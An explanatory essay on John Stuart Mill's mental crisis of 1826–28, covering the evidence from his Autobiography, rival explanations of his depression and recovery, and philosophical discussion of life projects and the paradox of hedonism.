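# Mill's mental crisis: would achieving all your goals make you happy?

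## Mill's question in 1826 and how he recovered

The mental crisis of John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) was a depression that began in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, and lifted in stages over the next two years. Mill later became the leading English philosopher of his time and wrote *A System of Logic* and *On Liberty*. At the time of the crisis, he was a clerk at the East India Company and worked for political and legal reform in his spare time. The crisis centered on whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once. He asked himself this question and found that the answer was no. Almost everything known about the episode comes from the chapter he devoted to it in his *Autobiography* (1873).

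### A successor to Bentham

Mill's father, James Mill, was a Scottish journalist and historian who believed that education could make nearly anything of a child. Within two months of John's birth, he wrote to another new father and proposed a contest to see which of them could exhibit "the most accomplished & virtuous young man" twenty years later, in the summer of 1826 (letter printed in Kinzer 2007, *J.S. Mill Revisited*).

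James Mill taught his son John himself. John began Greek at three and Latin at seven, and studied a full course of political economy at about thirteen. He later recalled doing his Greek at the table where his father was writing a history of British India, and asking him the meaning of every word he didn't know, because no Greek–English dictionary existed. He also had to teach his younger brothers and sisters, and was held almost as responsible for their lessons as for his own. Francis Place, a family friend who watched the lessons in 1817, thought the method the best he had ever seen but "excessively severe". He described a day when dinner was delayed until six because the girls had got a word wrong and John had missed the mistake. *The English Utilitarians* (Stephen, 1900) repeats that story and quotes an 1812 letter in which James Mill said he hoped the training would leave "a successor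 worthy of both of us".

The other half of "us" was Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and legal reformer whose chief disciple James Mill had become. Bentham founded modern utilitarianism, the view that actions and institutions are right insofar as they promote the happiness of everyone affected. By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, so his ethics rested on hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only displeasure bad. Someone can hold either view without the other, since a hedonist may care only about his own pleasure and a utilitarian may think that a good life contains more than pleasure. Bentham held both. In a passage that Brookings' *Mill's Mind* (2018) quotes, he also made a claim about motives, placing mankind under "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure, which determine both what people ought to do and what they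 will do.

In practice Bentham's principle meant many changes to the law and the constitution, including universal suffrage, annual parliaments and the secret ballot. John had grown up applying the principle, but he first read Bentham's own statement of it in the winter of 1821–22, at fifteen, in a French edition. He later wrote that by the last volume he had become "a different being". He now had a creed, even a religion in a good sense of the word, that he could spend his life spreading. He dated his ambition "to be a reformer of the world" to that winter.

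He set about it quickly. He founded a Utilitarian Society, which met at Bentham's house, and helped start a debating society in London. He wrote for the *Westminster Review*, the quarterly that Bentham paid for. In 1823, at seventeen, he took a post at the East India Company directly under his father.

### What the question took away

Mill used to congratulate himself on "the certainty of a happy life", because he had placed his happiness in something "durable and distant", the reform of the world. This made some sense. A man who sets his heart on a seat in Parliament may lose the election, or win it and find after a year that he has nothing left to want. Reforming the world seemed to avoid both risks, because some progress would always be possible and the work would never be finished.

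In 1826 Mill asked himself, "Suppose that all your objects in life were realized", and that every change in institutions and opinions he was looking forward to could take effect "at this very instant". Would that be a great joy and happiness to him? "An irrepressible self-consciousness", he wrote, answered "No!" Until then, his goals had been distant enough that he hadn't had to find out whether achieving them would please him. Once he imagined them achieved, he could no longer point to the progress still to come.

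Mill took the answer very hard. He had expected to find his happiness in pursuing his goal day by day, and had assumed that the goal was what made the pursuit interesting. Now that the goal no longer appealed to him, he could not see how working toward it could ever interest him again. It seemed to him that he had nothing left to live for.

Mill's "No!" answered the question of whether the reforms would make him happy, not whether they would be good. A utilitarian can give the same answer and still think that the reforms ought to happen, since everybody's happiness counts and one person's is a very small part of the total. Mill said that he never wavered in taking happiness as the test of conduct and the end of life. He lost the belief that by working for the general happiness he had secured his own.

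### From autumn 1826 to autumn 1828

Mill was already in low spirits when he asked himself the question. He describes "a dull state of nerves, such as everybody is occasionally liable to", in which things that pleased him at other times left him indifferent. His answer therefore cannot have started the low mood, though by his account it turned a passing mood into a calamity.

Mill hoped at first that his depression would lift by itself, but a night's sleep did not help, and for some months it grew worse. He told nobody. His father had planned his whole education without foreseeing such a result, and Mill thought his father could not remedy it. He could think of no friend who would understand.

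Through the winter of 1826–27 Mill went on with his usual occupations "mechanically, by the mere force of habit". He even wrote and gave several speeches at the debating society. He spoke there for four years, and this was the only year he later remembered almost nothing about. He often asked himself whether he was bound to go on living, and generally answered that he could not bear it beyond a year.

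No more than half that time had passed, so it was no later than about the spring of 1827, when Mill happened to read the memoirs of Jean-François Marmontel, an eighteenth-century French writer. Marmontel describes how his father died and left the family in distress, and how he, still a boy, felt and made them feel that he would be everything to them. Mill pictured the scene and cried. He had believed that all feeling was dead in him, and his tears were evidence that it wasn't. He wrote that he was not "a stock or a stone". After that he began to find some pleasure again in sunshine, books, conversation and public affairs, and a moderate excitement in working for his opinions.

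Mill then had several relapses, some lasting many months, and the countryside relieved one of the longest. In the worst period he had read all of Byron, hoping that a poet of strong passions might rouse some in him, but he felt worse afterward because Byron's state of mind was too like his own. In the autumn of 1828 he picked up Wordsworth's shorter poems out of curiosity, expecting nothing. They helped, partly because he found in them pleasures that did not come from struggle and would outlast the reform of society. He dates his gradual but complete escape from "habitual depression" to this reading.

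Mill concluded from these years that a person becomes happy only by aiming at something other than his own happiness. He also concluded that cultivating the feelings is as necessary as training the intellect or improving the outward arrangements of society.

### How good the evidence is

According to Kinzer, the *Autobiography* is the only source for Mill's crisis. No letter, diary or other document from the time mentions it, and if friends or relations noticed anything odd, nothing they wrote about it survives. Henry Cole, who became a close friend, first met Mill on 7 November 1826, when Mill by his own account was already ill or about to be. Cole's diary entry for that day records only the introduction. The lack of other evidence fits Mill's statement that he hid his condition and kept working, but it would fit equally well if the illness had been milder than he later described.

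Mill also wrote his memoir long after the crisis. Robbins (1981), in *Mill's Autobiography, Literary Essays*, introduces an edition that sets Mill's draft beside his final text. Mill wrote the draft in 1853–54, so he was forty-seven when he worded the famous question he recalled asking himself at twenty. His wife Harriet struck out some passages of the draft in pencil and rewrote others. He revised it in 1861, after her death, making about 2,600 substantive changes, and wrote the last part in the winter of 1869–70. The book came out on 17 October 1873, five months after he died.

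In 1861 Mill revised his account of the crisis itself. He compared his low mood to that of Methodist converts when they first feel "conviction of sin", and added that his case was probably "by no means so peculiar as I fancied it". So a reader who finds the illness rather ordinary is partly following Mill's own judgement in his fifties. Other revisions removed feeling from the book. Harriet cancelled a passage in which Mill said that he grew up "in the absence of love and in the presence of fear". Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, notes that Mill announces the end of his depression twice, once after Marmontel and again after Wordsworth. She argues that he needed the second ending because the first, a burst of tears, looked too much like the mechanical reaction to a stimulus that he wanted to leave behind. She may be right, but relapses could also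 explain why he described two endings.

Mill wanted his *Autobiography* to show the successive phases of a mind "always pressing forward", and a breakdown that separates a narrow youth from a broader manhood suits that purpose very well. Kinzer recommends relying on the book for information about Mill's early years but treating its judgements with caution.

There is better evidence for Mill's recovery than for his breakdown. In January 1829, a few months after he says he first read Wordsworth, Mill spoke for two hours in a debate on whether Wordsworth was a greater poet than Byron. Cole's diary mentions the speech, and in the part of the text that survives, Mill says he learned from Wordsworth how to "keep up a constant freshness in the emotions which objects excite". A young man who had lost that freshness and regained it might well talk like this. The claim of a complete cure is overstated,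 though. Mill later told Thomas Carlyle, whom he first met in September 1831, that he owed his most valuable insights to occasional fits of dejection, and that another seemed to be coming on.

### Overwork, ambition and the father

Alexander Bain, who knew Mill from the early 1840s and wrote one of the first biographies of him, attributed the depression to overwork, as did Leslie Stephen. In 1825 and 1826, on top of his office work, articles and debates, Mill turned Bentham's disordered manuscripts, barely legible to anyone without practice, into the five volumes of the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*. Stephen thought the strain of Mill's childhood studies had already harmed his health.

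Fatigue explains Mill's dull state of nerves quite well, but it explains less well why he became preoccupied with that question, or why the mood lasted. Mill had finished with Bentham's manuscripts by the autumn of 1826, and the worst months came afterwards. Rest doesn't seem to have cured him either, since he kept up his usual work all winter. Robbins accepts Mill's statement that he never carried on his pursuits more vigorously than between 1822 and 1828. Kinzer reports that most later biographers accept that overwork played some part in making him vulnerable, which seems about right.

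In a 1991 book that Kinzer discusses, Janice Carlisle traces the crisis to a blocked career. Mill wanted to sit in Parliament, but employees of the East India Company could not. She argues that he lost the hope of being a practical reformer when his apprenticeship there ended in May 1826, a few months before the depression began. The timing fits, but Mill's father also worked for the Company, and Mill regarded him as a highly effective reformer. Kinzer doubts that Mill ever saw the post as shutting him out of practical politics.

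Psychoanalysts focused on Mill's father. Sterba (1947), in *The 'Mental Crisis' of John Stuart Mill*, reviewed A. W. Levi's 1945 article of the same title, and others have discussed the case since. As Kinzer sets out the argument, the crisis stemmed from a wish for James Mill's death. The evidence is the Marmontel scene, in which a father dies and his son takes his place. Mill, who had felt nothing for months, burst into tears when he read it and began to recover. What he says elsewhere about his childhood gives this some support. He feared his father, lived in his house, worked under him at the office, and is known to have openly defied him only once, over two friends whom James Mill had treated rudely. It may also be relevant that Mill kept the scene in a book from which he and Harriet had removed so much about his father, and that he apparently saw nothing compromising in it.

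But the scene can be read in other ways. The boy in Marmontel grieves, and he promises to look after people who need him. Mill had just spent a winter believing that he cared for nobody's good, including his own, and a picture of someone suddenly caring very much might have moved him whoever had died. Kinzer accepts that an unconscious wish may have played some part, but objects to singling it out from feelings that also included gratitude, loyalty and the fear of loss. In Kinzer's own account, by 1826 John was writing articles that no longer merely repeated what he had learned, and his father had little left to teach him. John still lacked a settled emotional life, which James Mill could not give him. This account fits the dates without assuming an unconscious wish, although it also relies on Mill's word for what he felt.

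Mill himself thought that his education had trained him to analyse everything, and that this habit had worn his feelings away. He did not blame fatigue, ambition or his father's character.

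## Why success might bring no joy

From the thought that accomplished reforms would not delight him, Mill went straight to the thought that he had nothing left to live for. He did not write the steps out as an argument, but he seems to have reasoned like this:

1. All his happiness was to come from pursuing the reform of the world.
2. A pursuit can please him only if its end does.
3. The end, when he imagines it fully achieved, gives him no joy.
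4. So the pursuit cannot please him either, and he has no other source of happiness.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is open to doubt.

The first premise is true of Mill's plans. He wrote that other pleasures were only "flowers" to pick up "by the way", and even the friends he wanted were fellow workers in the cause. But the premise was not true of what could please him, since when he began to recover, he enjoyed sunshine and books without having to reform anything.

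### Wanting the end and enjoying the pursuit

People often enjoy pursuing something they have no use for. Someone who spends an hour on a crossword doesn't want a filled-in grid, and would be annoyed if a friend handed her one. So people can enjoy a pursuit even when its end doesn't please them.

The premise is more plausible for Mill than for someone doing a crossword. He worked for reform because he thought it mattered, and that kind of work tends to become drudgery when the worker stops wanting the result. But his finding that success would not make him happy doesn't show that his goals were not worth pursuing. That would follow only if the sole reason to pursue a goal were the joy it brings the person pursuing it. Suppose a woman pays for cataract operations in a country she will never visit, and feels little when she hears that the patients can see. The operations were still good for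 the patients, and she still had an excellent reason to pay for them.

Bentham's theory of motives made it harder for Mill to distinguish these claims. If pleasure and pain determine everything people do, a man has no motive to pursue a goal that he expects will bring him no pleasure, however much good it would do others.

### A forecast made in low spirits

Mill asked himself the question when he had stopped enjoying ordinary pleasures. He says that his vanity and ambition had dried up as completely as his benevolence, and that music, his great pleasure since childhood, did nothing for him that winter. Someone in that state will probably say no when he asks himself whether anything would delight him, even a fortune or a seat in Parliament. Mill's "No!" is therefore good evidence of his condition in the autumn of 1826, but rather poor evidence about whether achieving reform would bring joy.

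It doesn't follow that his earlier confidence, which was also an untested forecast, had been right.

One online commenter found Mill's answer hard to imagine and was quite confident they would feel great joy if factory farming ended at that moment. They had also never identified their happiness entirely with reforming the world, which may matter as much as the difference between their mood and Mill's. Mill asked whether success would be "a great joy and happiness", without separating the joy of hearing the news from the happiness of the life that follows. A person who has other things that make them happy can look forward to the joy without relying on it for all their happiness.

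Klug and Maier (2015), in *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being*, pooled 85 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.43 between success in pursuing personal goals and well-being. The correlation was stronger in studies that measured progress toward a goal than in those that measured attainment. Some of the correlation may exist because happy people get more done. Still, the stronger link with progress fits Mill's original plan to get his happiness from progress that would never run out.

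*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) compared assistant professors' forecasts of how happy they would be in the years after winning or failing to win tenure, a permanent post, with the happiness of former assistant professors who had already had their decisions. The forecasters expected the outcome to make a large difference for the first five years. Among people whose decisions fell within the previous five years, those who had won tenure were not reliably happier than those who had not. The forecasts and the later happiness ratings came from different people, and tenure is a personal gain, unlike the end of a law that harms millions. But if the result applies to Mill's case, his "No!" was too gloomy about the first weeks after the reforms and may have been closer to the truth about the years after that than his old certainty was.

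### How analysis wore the feelings away

Mill explained his answer differently, using associationism, the psychology his father had taught him. In this theory, likes and dislikes form when experience and education link ideas with pleasure or pain. For example, if a child is praised whenever she shares her toys, she comes to link sharing with the pleasure of praise, and in time the idea of sharing pleases her even when nobody is there to praise her. Mill's father, James, concluded that a teacher should attach pleasure as firmly as possible to whatever benefits mankind, and pain to whatever harms it. Mazlish points out in *Mental Crisis* that throughout the crisis, the younger Mill was deeply involved in composing his father's treatise on the theory, *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*.

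Mill still thought the doctrine unanswerable, but he decided that his teachers had applied it carelessly. They had relied on praise and blame, reward and punishment. He did not doubt that these could produce desires strong enough to last a lifetime, if the teacher began early and never let up. But the links they create between an act and pleasure or pain are artificial. Sharing pleases a child because adults chose to praise it, and they could have praised something else, whereas fire burns the hand whatever anyone thinks about it. Mill thought such artificial links would last only if they became practically unbreakable before the child got into the habit of analysis.

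Mill used "analysis" to mean, among other things, mentally separating ideas that are linked only by chance. This is useful because many prejudices consist of such ideas. Analysis strengthens the link between things that go together in nature, such as fire and burns, because a person sees more clearly that one causes the other. It therefore improves beliefs about causes and effects, and about which means lead to which ends. But it weakens any link that is "a mere matter of feeling". A boy who learns to analyse very early may grow up knowing how to get the secret ballot through Parliament but no longer caring whether it passes. On this theory, only bodily pleasures are safe from analysis, because they don't depend on association, and Mill was convinced that they could not make life desirable on their own.

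This is why he described himself as stranded at the start of his voyage "with a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail". The equipment and the rudder are his knowledge and his skill in choosing means. The sail is desire, without which he could know where to go and still not move. He couldn't reason himself into that desire. He still believed that sympathy with mankind was among the surest sources of happiness, but "to know that a feeling would make me happy" did not give him the feeling. He also attributed his loss of ambition to having won some distinction before he had learned to want it badly, which had left him blasé.

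The theory explains fairly well how a man could go on thinking competently while caring about nothing, but it predicts too much. If analysis dissolves every acquired pleasure, Mill could have recovered only by giving up analysis, and he never did. Mill therefore limits the claim, saying that analysis wears away the feelings when a person cultivates no other mental habit alongside it. His delight in Wordsworth convinced him that he had nothing to fear from analysis. Even the limited claim is doubtful as a general rule. A man may know that he loves a certain hymn because his mother used to sing it, and love it no less. Depression also dulls benevolence, ambition and the enjoyment of music all at once, even without analysis.

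### Pleasures that reasons do not support

On Mill's account, a better teacher might have prevented the crisis by making the links stronger. Elizabeth Anderson and Candace Vogler instead blame the kind of pleasure he had learned to live for. Fox's *Two Pessimisms in Mill* summarizes their shared view that a life devoted to merely subjective pleasures is unhappy because such pleasures dissolve in the face of reason. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), Anderson treats Mill's early life as a test that Bentham's theory of the good failed. Vogler adds in *John Stuart Mill's Deliberative Landscape* (2001) that Mill never escaped the moral psychology he was raised on, and she traces a deep tension in his mature work to it.

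*Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* traces the problem to Bentham's view that pushpin, a simple game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. On this view, nothing about poetry makes it more fitting to enjoy. Likewise, Mill could have found his own happiness equally well in some large and distant goal other than reform, and when he recognized this, he felt cut off from reform.

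A follower of Bentham could reply that reform is not arbitrary, since it makes other people happy and pushpin tournaments mostly don't. That is a good reason to bring reform about, but less clearly a reason to be glad of it, because for Bentham gladness is just another pleasure, which a person either has or lacks. Anderson and Vogler seem to be right that this leaves a gap, and that more praise in the schoolroom would not have filled it.

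Colin Heydt, again in Fox's summary, argues that Mill had devoted himself to finite objects, which stop giving people pleasure too soon. Mill did have this fear. During his recovery he loved the melodies of Weber's opera *Oberon*, but then tormented himself with the thought that the octave allows only so many beautiful combinations and that composers must have found most of them. Heydt's explanation fits reform less easily, because Mill had chosen reform precisely for being inexhaustible, so the explanation works only from the moment Mill imagined his reforms completed.

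### One project for a whole life

Elijah Millgram, a philosopher at the University of Utah, uses Mill's life as a case against the idea that a life gets its meaning from one large project. In *Elijah Millgram on the Philosophical Life* (2021), a Conversations with Tyler interview, he said that a single project pushes everything else out, and its owner works harder and harder to make all the parts fit together. As it becomes more tightly wound, it "starts to develop fissures", and he ends up without the unified life he wanted. Millgram thinks a life with several projects may well be fine, and he does not call Mill's life a failure. In 2011, according to Fox, he had emphasized rigid habits, which separate what a person does from what he is moved to do. This description fits Mill's winter of mechanical work.

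McCabe (2020) was not persuaded by Millgram's book *John Stuart Mill and the Meaning of Life*, which she reviewed under the same title. Millgram says that the crisis began when Mill read Bentham's work for himself and saw how narrow and badly written it was. The timing is possible, since Mill had just spent many months on Bentham's manuscripts, but McCabe notes that this is not the cause Mill gives. She also shows that Millgram stretches the evidence. He cites Mill's daily "inedible" breakfast as a sign of self-denial, but it was a boiled egg, bread and butter, and tea. She adds that Mill's letters and diaries show he was content with his life on the whole and enjoyed walking, botany, the piano, his cat and his canaries.

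McCabe's most important objection is that Mill's case proves little about life projects, because James Mill and Bentham chose his project and trained him for it when he was a child. A sensible defender of life projects would say that a project gives meaning when a person chooses it, or at least reaffirms it as an adult. She also suggests that the fault may lie in utilitarianism, if people who single-mindedly pursue the general happiness tend to become unhappy themselves.

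These objections seriously weaken Millgram's general conclusion. They don't affect the more modest point that someone who expects all his happiness from one project has no other source of happiness when it stops pleasing him, whether he chose the project or inherited it.

### Finishing things

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, discusses Mill's breakdown in *The Midlife Crisis* (2014), where he argues that one form of midlife crisis arises because people's goals can be exhausted. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between telic and atelic activities. Telic activities, like walking home, aim at an end point that completes them. Atelic activities, like simply walking, have no such end point, so a person can stop doing them but can't finish them.

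Setiya thinks telic activities are, in a way, self-defeating. Someone who loves a project works to complete it, and completing it removes it from her life. He noticed this in himself at forty, when he had tenure, two books and some twenty articles, and could see that each paper he finished would lead to another. His remedy is to find more of life's value in atelic activities. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, he gives reading, parenting and spending time with friends as examples, and says people needn't change what they do, because most activities count as both telic and atelic. He would go on writing articles, but for the sake of doing philosophy. *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis* quotes his advice to solve a problem "in order to be at work".

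Bentham's program was in large part a list of laws for Parliament to pass, so the diagnosis explains why Mill felt empty when he imagined Parliament passing them all. But Mill complained that he no longer cared about the laws, not that he would have nothing left to do. Finishing a project doesn't explain his loss of interest, especially since he had only imagined finishing it.

Kauppinen argues in *Against Seizing the Day* that completing a project doesn't usually remove it from one's life. Someone who earns a philosophy degree, for example, can then see and pursue questions she could not have understood before. Finished projects can build on one another in this way for decades. But he grants that a person with "but one pursuit in life" will face the question "now what?" on achieving it, and Mill was in that position.

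Kauppinen also doubts the remedy. A life of aimless walks and hanging out with friends gives a person little to be proud of, and it can look as repetitive as a life of projects. Setiya doesn't recommend such a life, but Kauppinen thinks that looking for the atelic side of a project won't help if the project itself is pointless. An accountant who uses complex mathematics to swindle pensioners can't give his life meaning by concentrating on the mathematics. Schafer (2018), in *Living in the Present*, similarly worries that if telic activities lose their significance, their atelic counterparts may too. Kauppinen instead suggests taking on work that has a purpose but no end point, such as running a dog shelter or governing a country. A reformer might take some comfort in this, since even a country with perfect laws would need someone to govern it well.

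Ridge (2022), in *Midlife*, argues that having no end point does not make an activity inexhaustible. Two people who try to keep a ping-pong rally going forever have no finishing line, but one of them will eventually get tired and miss. They can start again, but so can chess players, and chess is telic. He also finds parenting an odd example, because it consists largely of small tasks with definite ends, like getting a child to brush his teeth, and parents spend some eighteen years preparing the child to leave.

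Ridge's alternative is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "striving play", in which a person adopts a goal for the sake of the activity of pursuing it. Twister players must really try to stay upright, even though the best moment is when everybody falls over. Ridge uses such games against Kauppinen's claim that nobody can coherently work at a problem while thinking it doesn't matter whether they solve it. The same games also count against Mill's assumption that a pursuit pleases only if its end does. Striving play also allows a kind of beauty that atelic activity lacks, since a chess move that wins the queen is beautiful only to someone who is trying to win.

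Curing cancer obviously matters in a way that winning at Twister doesn't, and for goals like this Ridge proposes an "impure" version of the attitude. The person values the goal but adopts it partly because the work is worth doing, and he welcomes success without letting his happiness depend on it. Mill already had part of this attitude before 1826, since he valued the reforms and got his enjoyment from working for them. Adopting it fully might have protected him when he asked himself whether achieving his goals would make him happy. It is unlikely to have cured him once he was ill, because by then he had stopped enjoying the work as well. The attitude also has a drawback in politics, since a reformer who lives for the campaign has some reason to prolong it, which would delay the reform for the people who need it.

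## The paradox of hedonism

Mill came out of his depression with what he called a theory of life. He still took happiness to be the goal of life, but he now thought that people reach it only if they do not make it their direct goal. They have to fix their minds on something else, such as the happiness of others, the improvement of mankind, or an art that they follow for its own sake, and then they find happiness "by the way". He warned, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so."

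Mill recommended this for the great majority of people, but not for everyone. He thought most people had only "a moderate degree of sensibility and of capacity for enjoyment". He didn't explain the exception, but the rest of the passage suggests a reason. Ordinary enjoyments, he wrote, are enough to make life pleasant when people take them in passing, but feel insufficient as soon as people make them the main object. Someone who enjoys a good dinner or a sunset far more than most people do might find them sufficient even then.

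The paradox of hedonism is the claim that aiming at one's own pleasure, or at nothing but pleasure, tends to prevent one from getting it. A man who goes to a party to have a good time may enjoy it less than a friend who went to see people, because he is pursuing pleasure. A woman may enjoy the same party until she spoils her pleasure by asking herself how much she is enjoying it. Both cases belong to the paradox, and they are easily confused with the case of a candidate who wins an election and feels flat. Her disappointment isn't an example of the paradox, because she was aiming at office rather than pleasure. With his "No!" of 1826, Mill was predicting a disappointment like hers.

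A person can also pursue pleasure without examining it, and vice versa. Someone can book a holiday purely for pleasure and never check his mood on the beach, and a patient who fills in a depression questionnaire examines her feelings without pursuing pleasure. But a person determined to feel good has an obvious reason to keep checking whether he does.

### Mill had already aimed at something else

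Mill's own breakdown poses a difficulty for his advice. He lists the improvement of mankind among the objects on which happy people fix their minds, but it had been his own object for nearly five years when he broke down.

A defender of Mill can reply that he had valued reform partly for what it would do for him. He wrote that he had placed his "whole reliance" on it as "a serious and permanent personal satisfaction to rest upon". He also called his dejection "egotistical", since he was grieving the ruin of his own "fabric of happiness". On this reading, the young Mill was pursuing his own happiness through reform, and his famous question tested whether he could rely on reform to provide it.

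This is right, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Mill also cared about reform for other people's sake, and says that the destiny of mankind was always in his thoughts. His mixed motives had served him well for several years. His own explanation of the collapse, that analysis had worn away his feelings, would apply just as well to a reformer who had never thought about his own happiness. Such a person can also suddenly find that he no longer cares. Mill's low mood also came before the question, so self-questioning cannot have started it.

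The advice is also hard to act on. A reader who takes up the improvement of mankind because Mill recommends it as the way to be happy is in roughly the same position as Mill at twenty. The advice works better for someone who already cares about something and can stop asking what she gets out of it.

Mill's recovery fits his theory better than his breakdown does. He turned to music and Byron for relief, and neither helped, but Wordsworth, whom he read without hoping for relief, did. This is still weak evidence, because severe depression spoils music and poetry for people whatever their reason for listening or reading.

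### Why the pursuit might fail

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic statement of the paradox in sermons he published in 1726. He argued there against the view that people act only from self-love. If self-love "wholly engrosses us" and leaves room for nothing else, he wrote, there can be no happiness or enjoyment of any kind. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick later named the paradox. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism*, Sidgwick drew a milder conclusion than Butler. He thought that people do better if they limit how far they consciously aim at happiness, and that once they know this, the paradox need not trouble them much in practice.

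Butler thought that pleasure depends on wanting other things. A thirsty walker enjoys water because she wants water. Someone who wanted nothing but pleasure would have no thirst, no curiosity and no team to support, so nothing could please him. *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* (Dietz, 2021) builds on this explanation because it would apply to any rational being, not just to humans with their particular weaknesses.

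In an earlier paper, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, Dietz explained the mechanism. Suppose that being pleased consists in wanting something and believing that one has it. A person who wants only to be pleased must then believe that he is pleased before he can be. But his only evidence for this belief would be the pleasure it is meant to produce. He is like a patient who knows that a placebo will cure him only if he believes it will. If he is rational, he has no grounds for starting to believe it.

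Pleasant surprises are a problem for this account. A woman thinking about her tax return walks past a bakery and enjoys the smell, though she had not been wanting it. Dietz could answer that she begins to want the smell when she notices it. But then it is unclear why someone who had wanted only pleasure couldn't begin to want the smell too.

Whether Butler's explanation works depends on what pleasure is, and Heathwood's *Hedonism* (2013) sets out the two main theories. If pleasure is a single sensation, in the same general category as a taste, a man who wants only that sensation can presumably get it from a hot bath, and Butler's explanation fails. If an experience is pleasant because the person likes or wants it, the explanation might work. Sidgwick took the second view because he could find no one quality common to refined intellectual enjoyments and coarse bodily ones.

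Mill's own explanation was that the enjoyments of life "will not bear a scrutinizing examination", so paying attention to a pleasure spoils it. This explanation doesn't depend on any theory of what pleasure is, and it will seem plausible to anyone who has spoiled a joke by explaining it.

The simplest explanation is that people are bad at finding pleasure because they mispredict what will please them. The assistant professors, for example, overestimated how much winning tenure would affect their happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the most plausible cause of the paradox. The explanation seems too general, though, because people also choose pensions badly, and few would conclude that they should stop caring about money. Poor judgment is a reason to look for better information, and a reason to aim at something other than pleasure only when better information is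 unavailable.

### Dietz's argument against hedonism

So far the paradox is a claim about psychology, and it isn't obvious why it should trouble a hedonist about well-being. Dietz tries to turn it into an objection. His target is a hedonist who also thinks that nothing is worth wanting for its own sake except what is good for somebody. With the steps slightly reworded, the argument runs:

1. Rational people do not want a thing for its own sake if they believe that it isn't worth wanting for its own sake.
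2. Hedonists believe that only pleasure is worth wanting for its own sake.
3. So rational hedonists want only pleasure for its own sake.
4. Rational people who want only pleasure for its own sake have great difficulty getting it.
5. So rational hedonists have great difficulty getting pleasure.
6. Other things equal, we should reject a theory of what is worth wanting if rational people who believe it have great difficulty getting what it counts as worth wanting.
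7. So, other things equal, we should reject hedonism.

The fourth step is the paradox itself, which relies on Butler's explanation. If the paradox came only from distraction or bad forecasts, a sufficiently rational hedonist might escape it.

Dietz supports the opening premise with examples. Something seems wrong with a medical student who insists that surgery is the only specialty worth wanting but has her heart set on dermatology. A man who realizes that beating a video game doesn't matter at all usually loses some of his passion for beating it. Tastes are harder to reconcile with the premise. Most people would laugh at the idea that chocolate ice cream is objectively more worth wanting than strawberry, yet it isn't irrational for them to want chocolate. Dietz answers that they may still think the taste is worth wanting for its own sake, because they happen to like it.

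A hedonist can reject this premise by following the philosopher Peter Railton, who in 1984 described a "sophisticated" agent. This agent accepts a theory about which outcomes are best without always thinking in its terms. A sophisticated hedonist would love hiking for its own sake, but would give it up if she came to believe that it no longer brought her pleasure. She checks her life against the theory now and then, and doesn't think about it while hiking. Such people seem to exist and seem sane. Dietz would object that she wants hiking for itself while believing that it isn't worth wanting for itself. She could reasonably answer that the arrangement makes her happy and that she knows why she keeps it.

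Derek Parfit's reply challenges the sixth step. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that a theory may be true even though people who try to follow it directly do worse by its standards. If an evil demon tortured everyone who believed in hedonism, that would make the belief disastrous but not false. Dietz accepts this about the demon case, so he limits the requirement to rational people in fairly normal circumstances. He defends this narrower requirement on the ground that ethics is meant to guide us. But Heathwood points out that hedonism about well-being is not advice on how to get a good life, and doesn't even imply that people should pursue pleasure. Mill held this combination of views. The reply seems strong enough to leave Dietz with a tie-breaker at most, though he claims little more than that, given his qualification "other things equal".

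Dietz himself offers hedonists a reply to the second step. They could hold that hiking is good for a person in itself, because she takes pleasure in it. Pleasure then explains why hiking is good but is not itself the thing that is good, so a rational hedonist can want to hike for the sake of hiking. The problem is that every pleasure must then be pleasure in something. A cheerful mood about nothing in particular would not make a life any better, which is an odd result for a hedonist.

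Rejecting hedonism doesn't necessarily avoid the paradox. Some philosophers think that a good life consists in getting what one wants, but Dietz argues that someone who wanted only to get what they wanted would have nothing to get.

### A group that wants only one another's pleasure

Dietz argues that being unselfish only partly protects people from the paradox. An altruist who wants only pleasure, for herself and others, can be glad when her neighbors enjoy themselves. But she can't enjoy pizza or films herself, because she has no interest in them for their own sake.

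The trouble gets worse when everyone is like her. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara spend an evening together, and the only thing each of them wants for its own sake is for the other two to be pleased. There is soup and music, but Ann has no wish for either, so neither can please her. She would be pleased if Ben or Cara were, but Ben is waiting for Ann and Cara, and Cara for Ann and Ben. As a result, nobody enjoys anything, even though nobody is selfish. It wouldn't help if each of them also wanted their own pleasure.

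Now suppose Cara starts to want the soup. She enjoys it, which gives Ann and Ben what they wanted, and their pleasure gives her more. One ordinary desire is therefore enough for all three to enjoy the evening. On the theory that pleasure requires only a desire and a belief that it is satisfied, false beliefs would also be enough. If each of them wrongly believed that the others were enjoying themselves, all three would be pleased, and their beliefs would become true. Dietz's rational people cannot start this way, because they have no initial evidence for those beliefs.

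No real group is like this, since real people get hungry. But the example shows why Mill was wise to include "some art or pursuit" in his list of objects. People can promote the general happiness only if somebody, possibly themselves, also cares about something else, such as soup.

### Experiments on trying to be happy

Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) tested the paradox more directly in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*. They had people listen to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, chosen because its discords make it neither plainly pleasant nor plainly unpleasant. One group just listened, another tried to feel as happy as possible, a third reported their happiness from moment to moment on a sliding scale, and a fourth did both. All four groups rated their happiness and mood before and after the music.

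Monitoring lowered the happiness ratings, and trying to be happy mainly lowered the mood ratings. Schooler and colleagues called the results preliminary and offered another explanation. Listeners who monitored their feelings may just have noticed that Stravinsky had not cheered them up, while the others may have assumed the music had. The instructions were also so transparent that some participants may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

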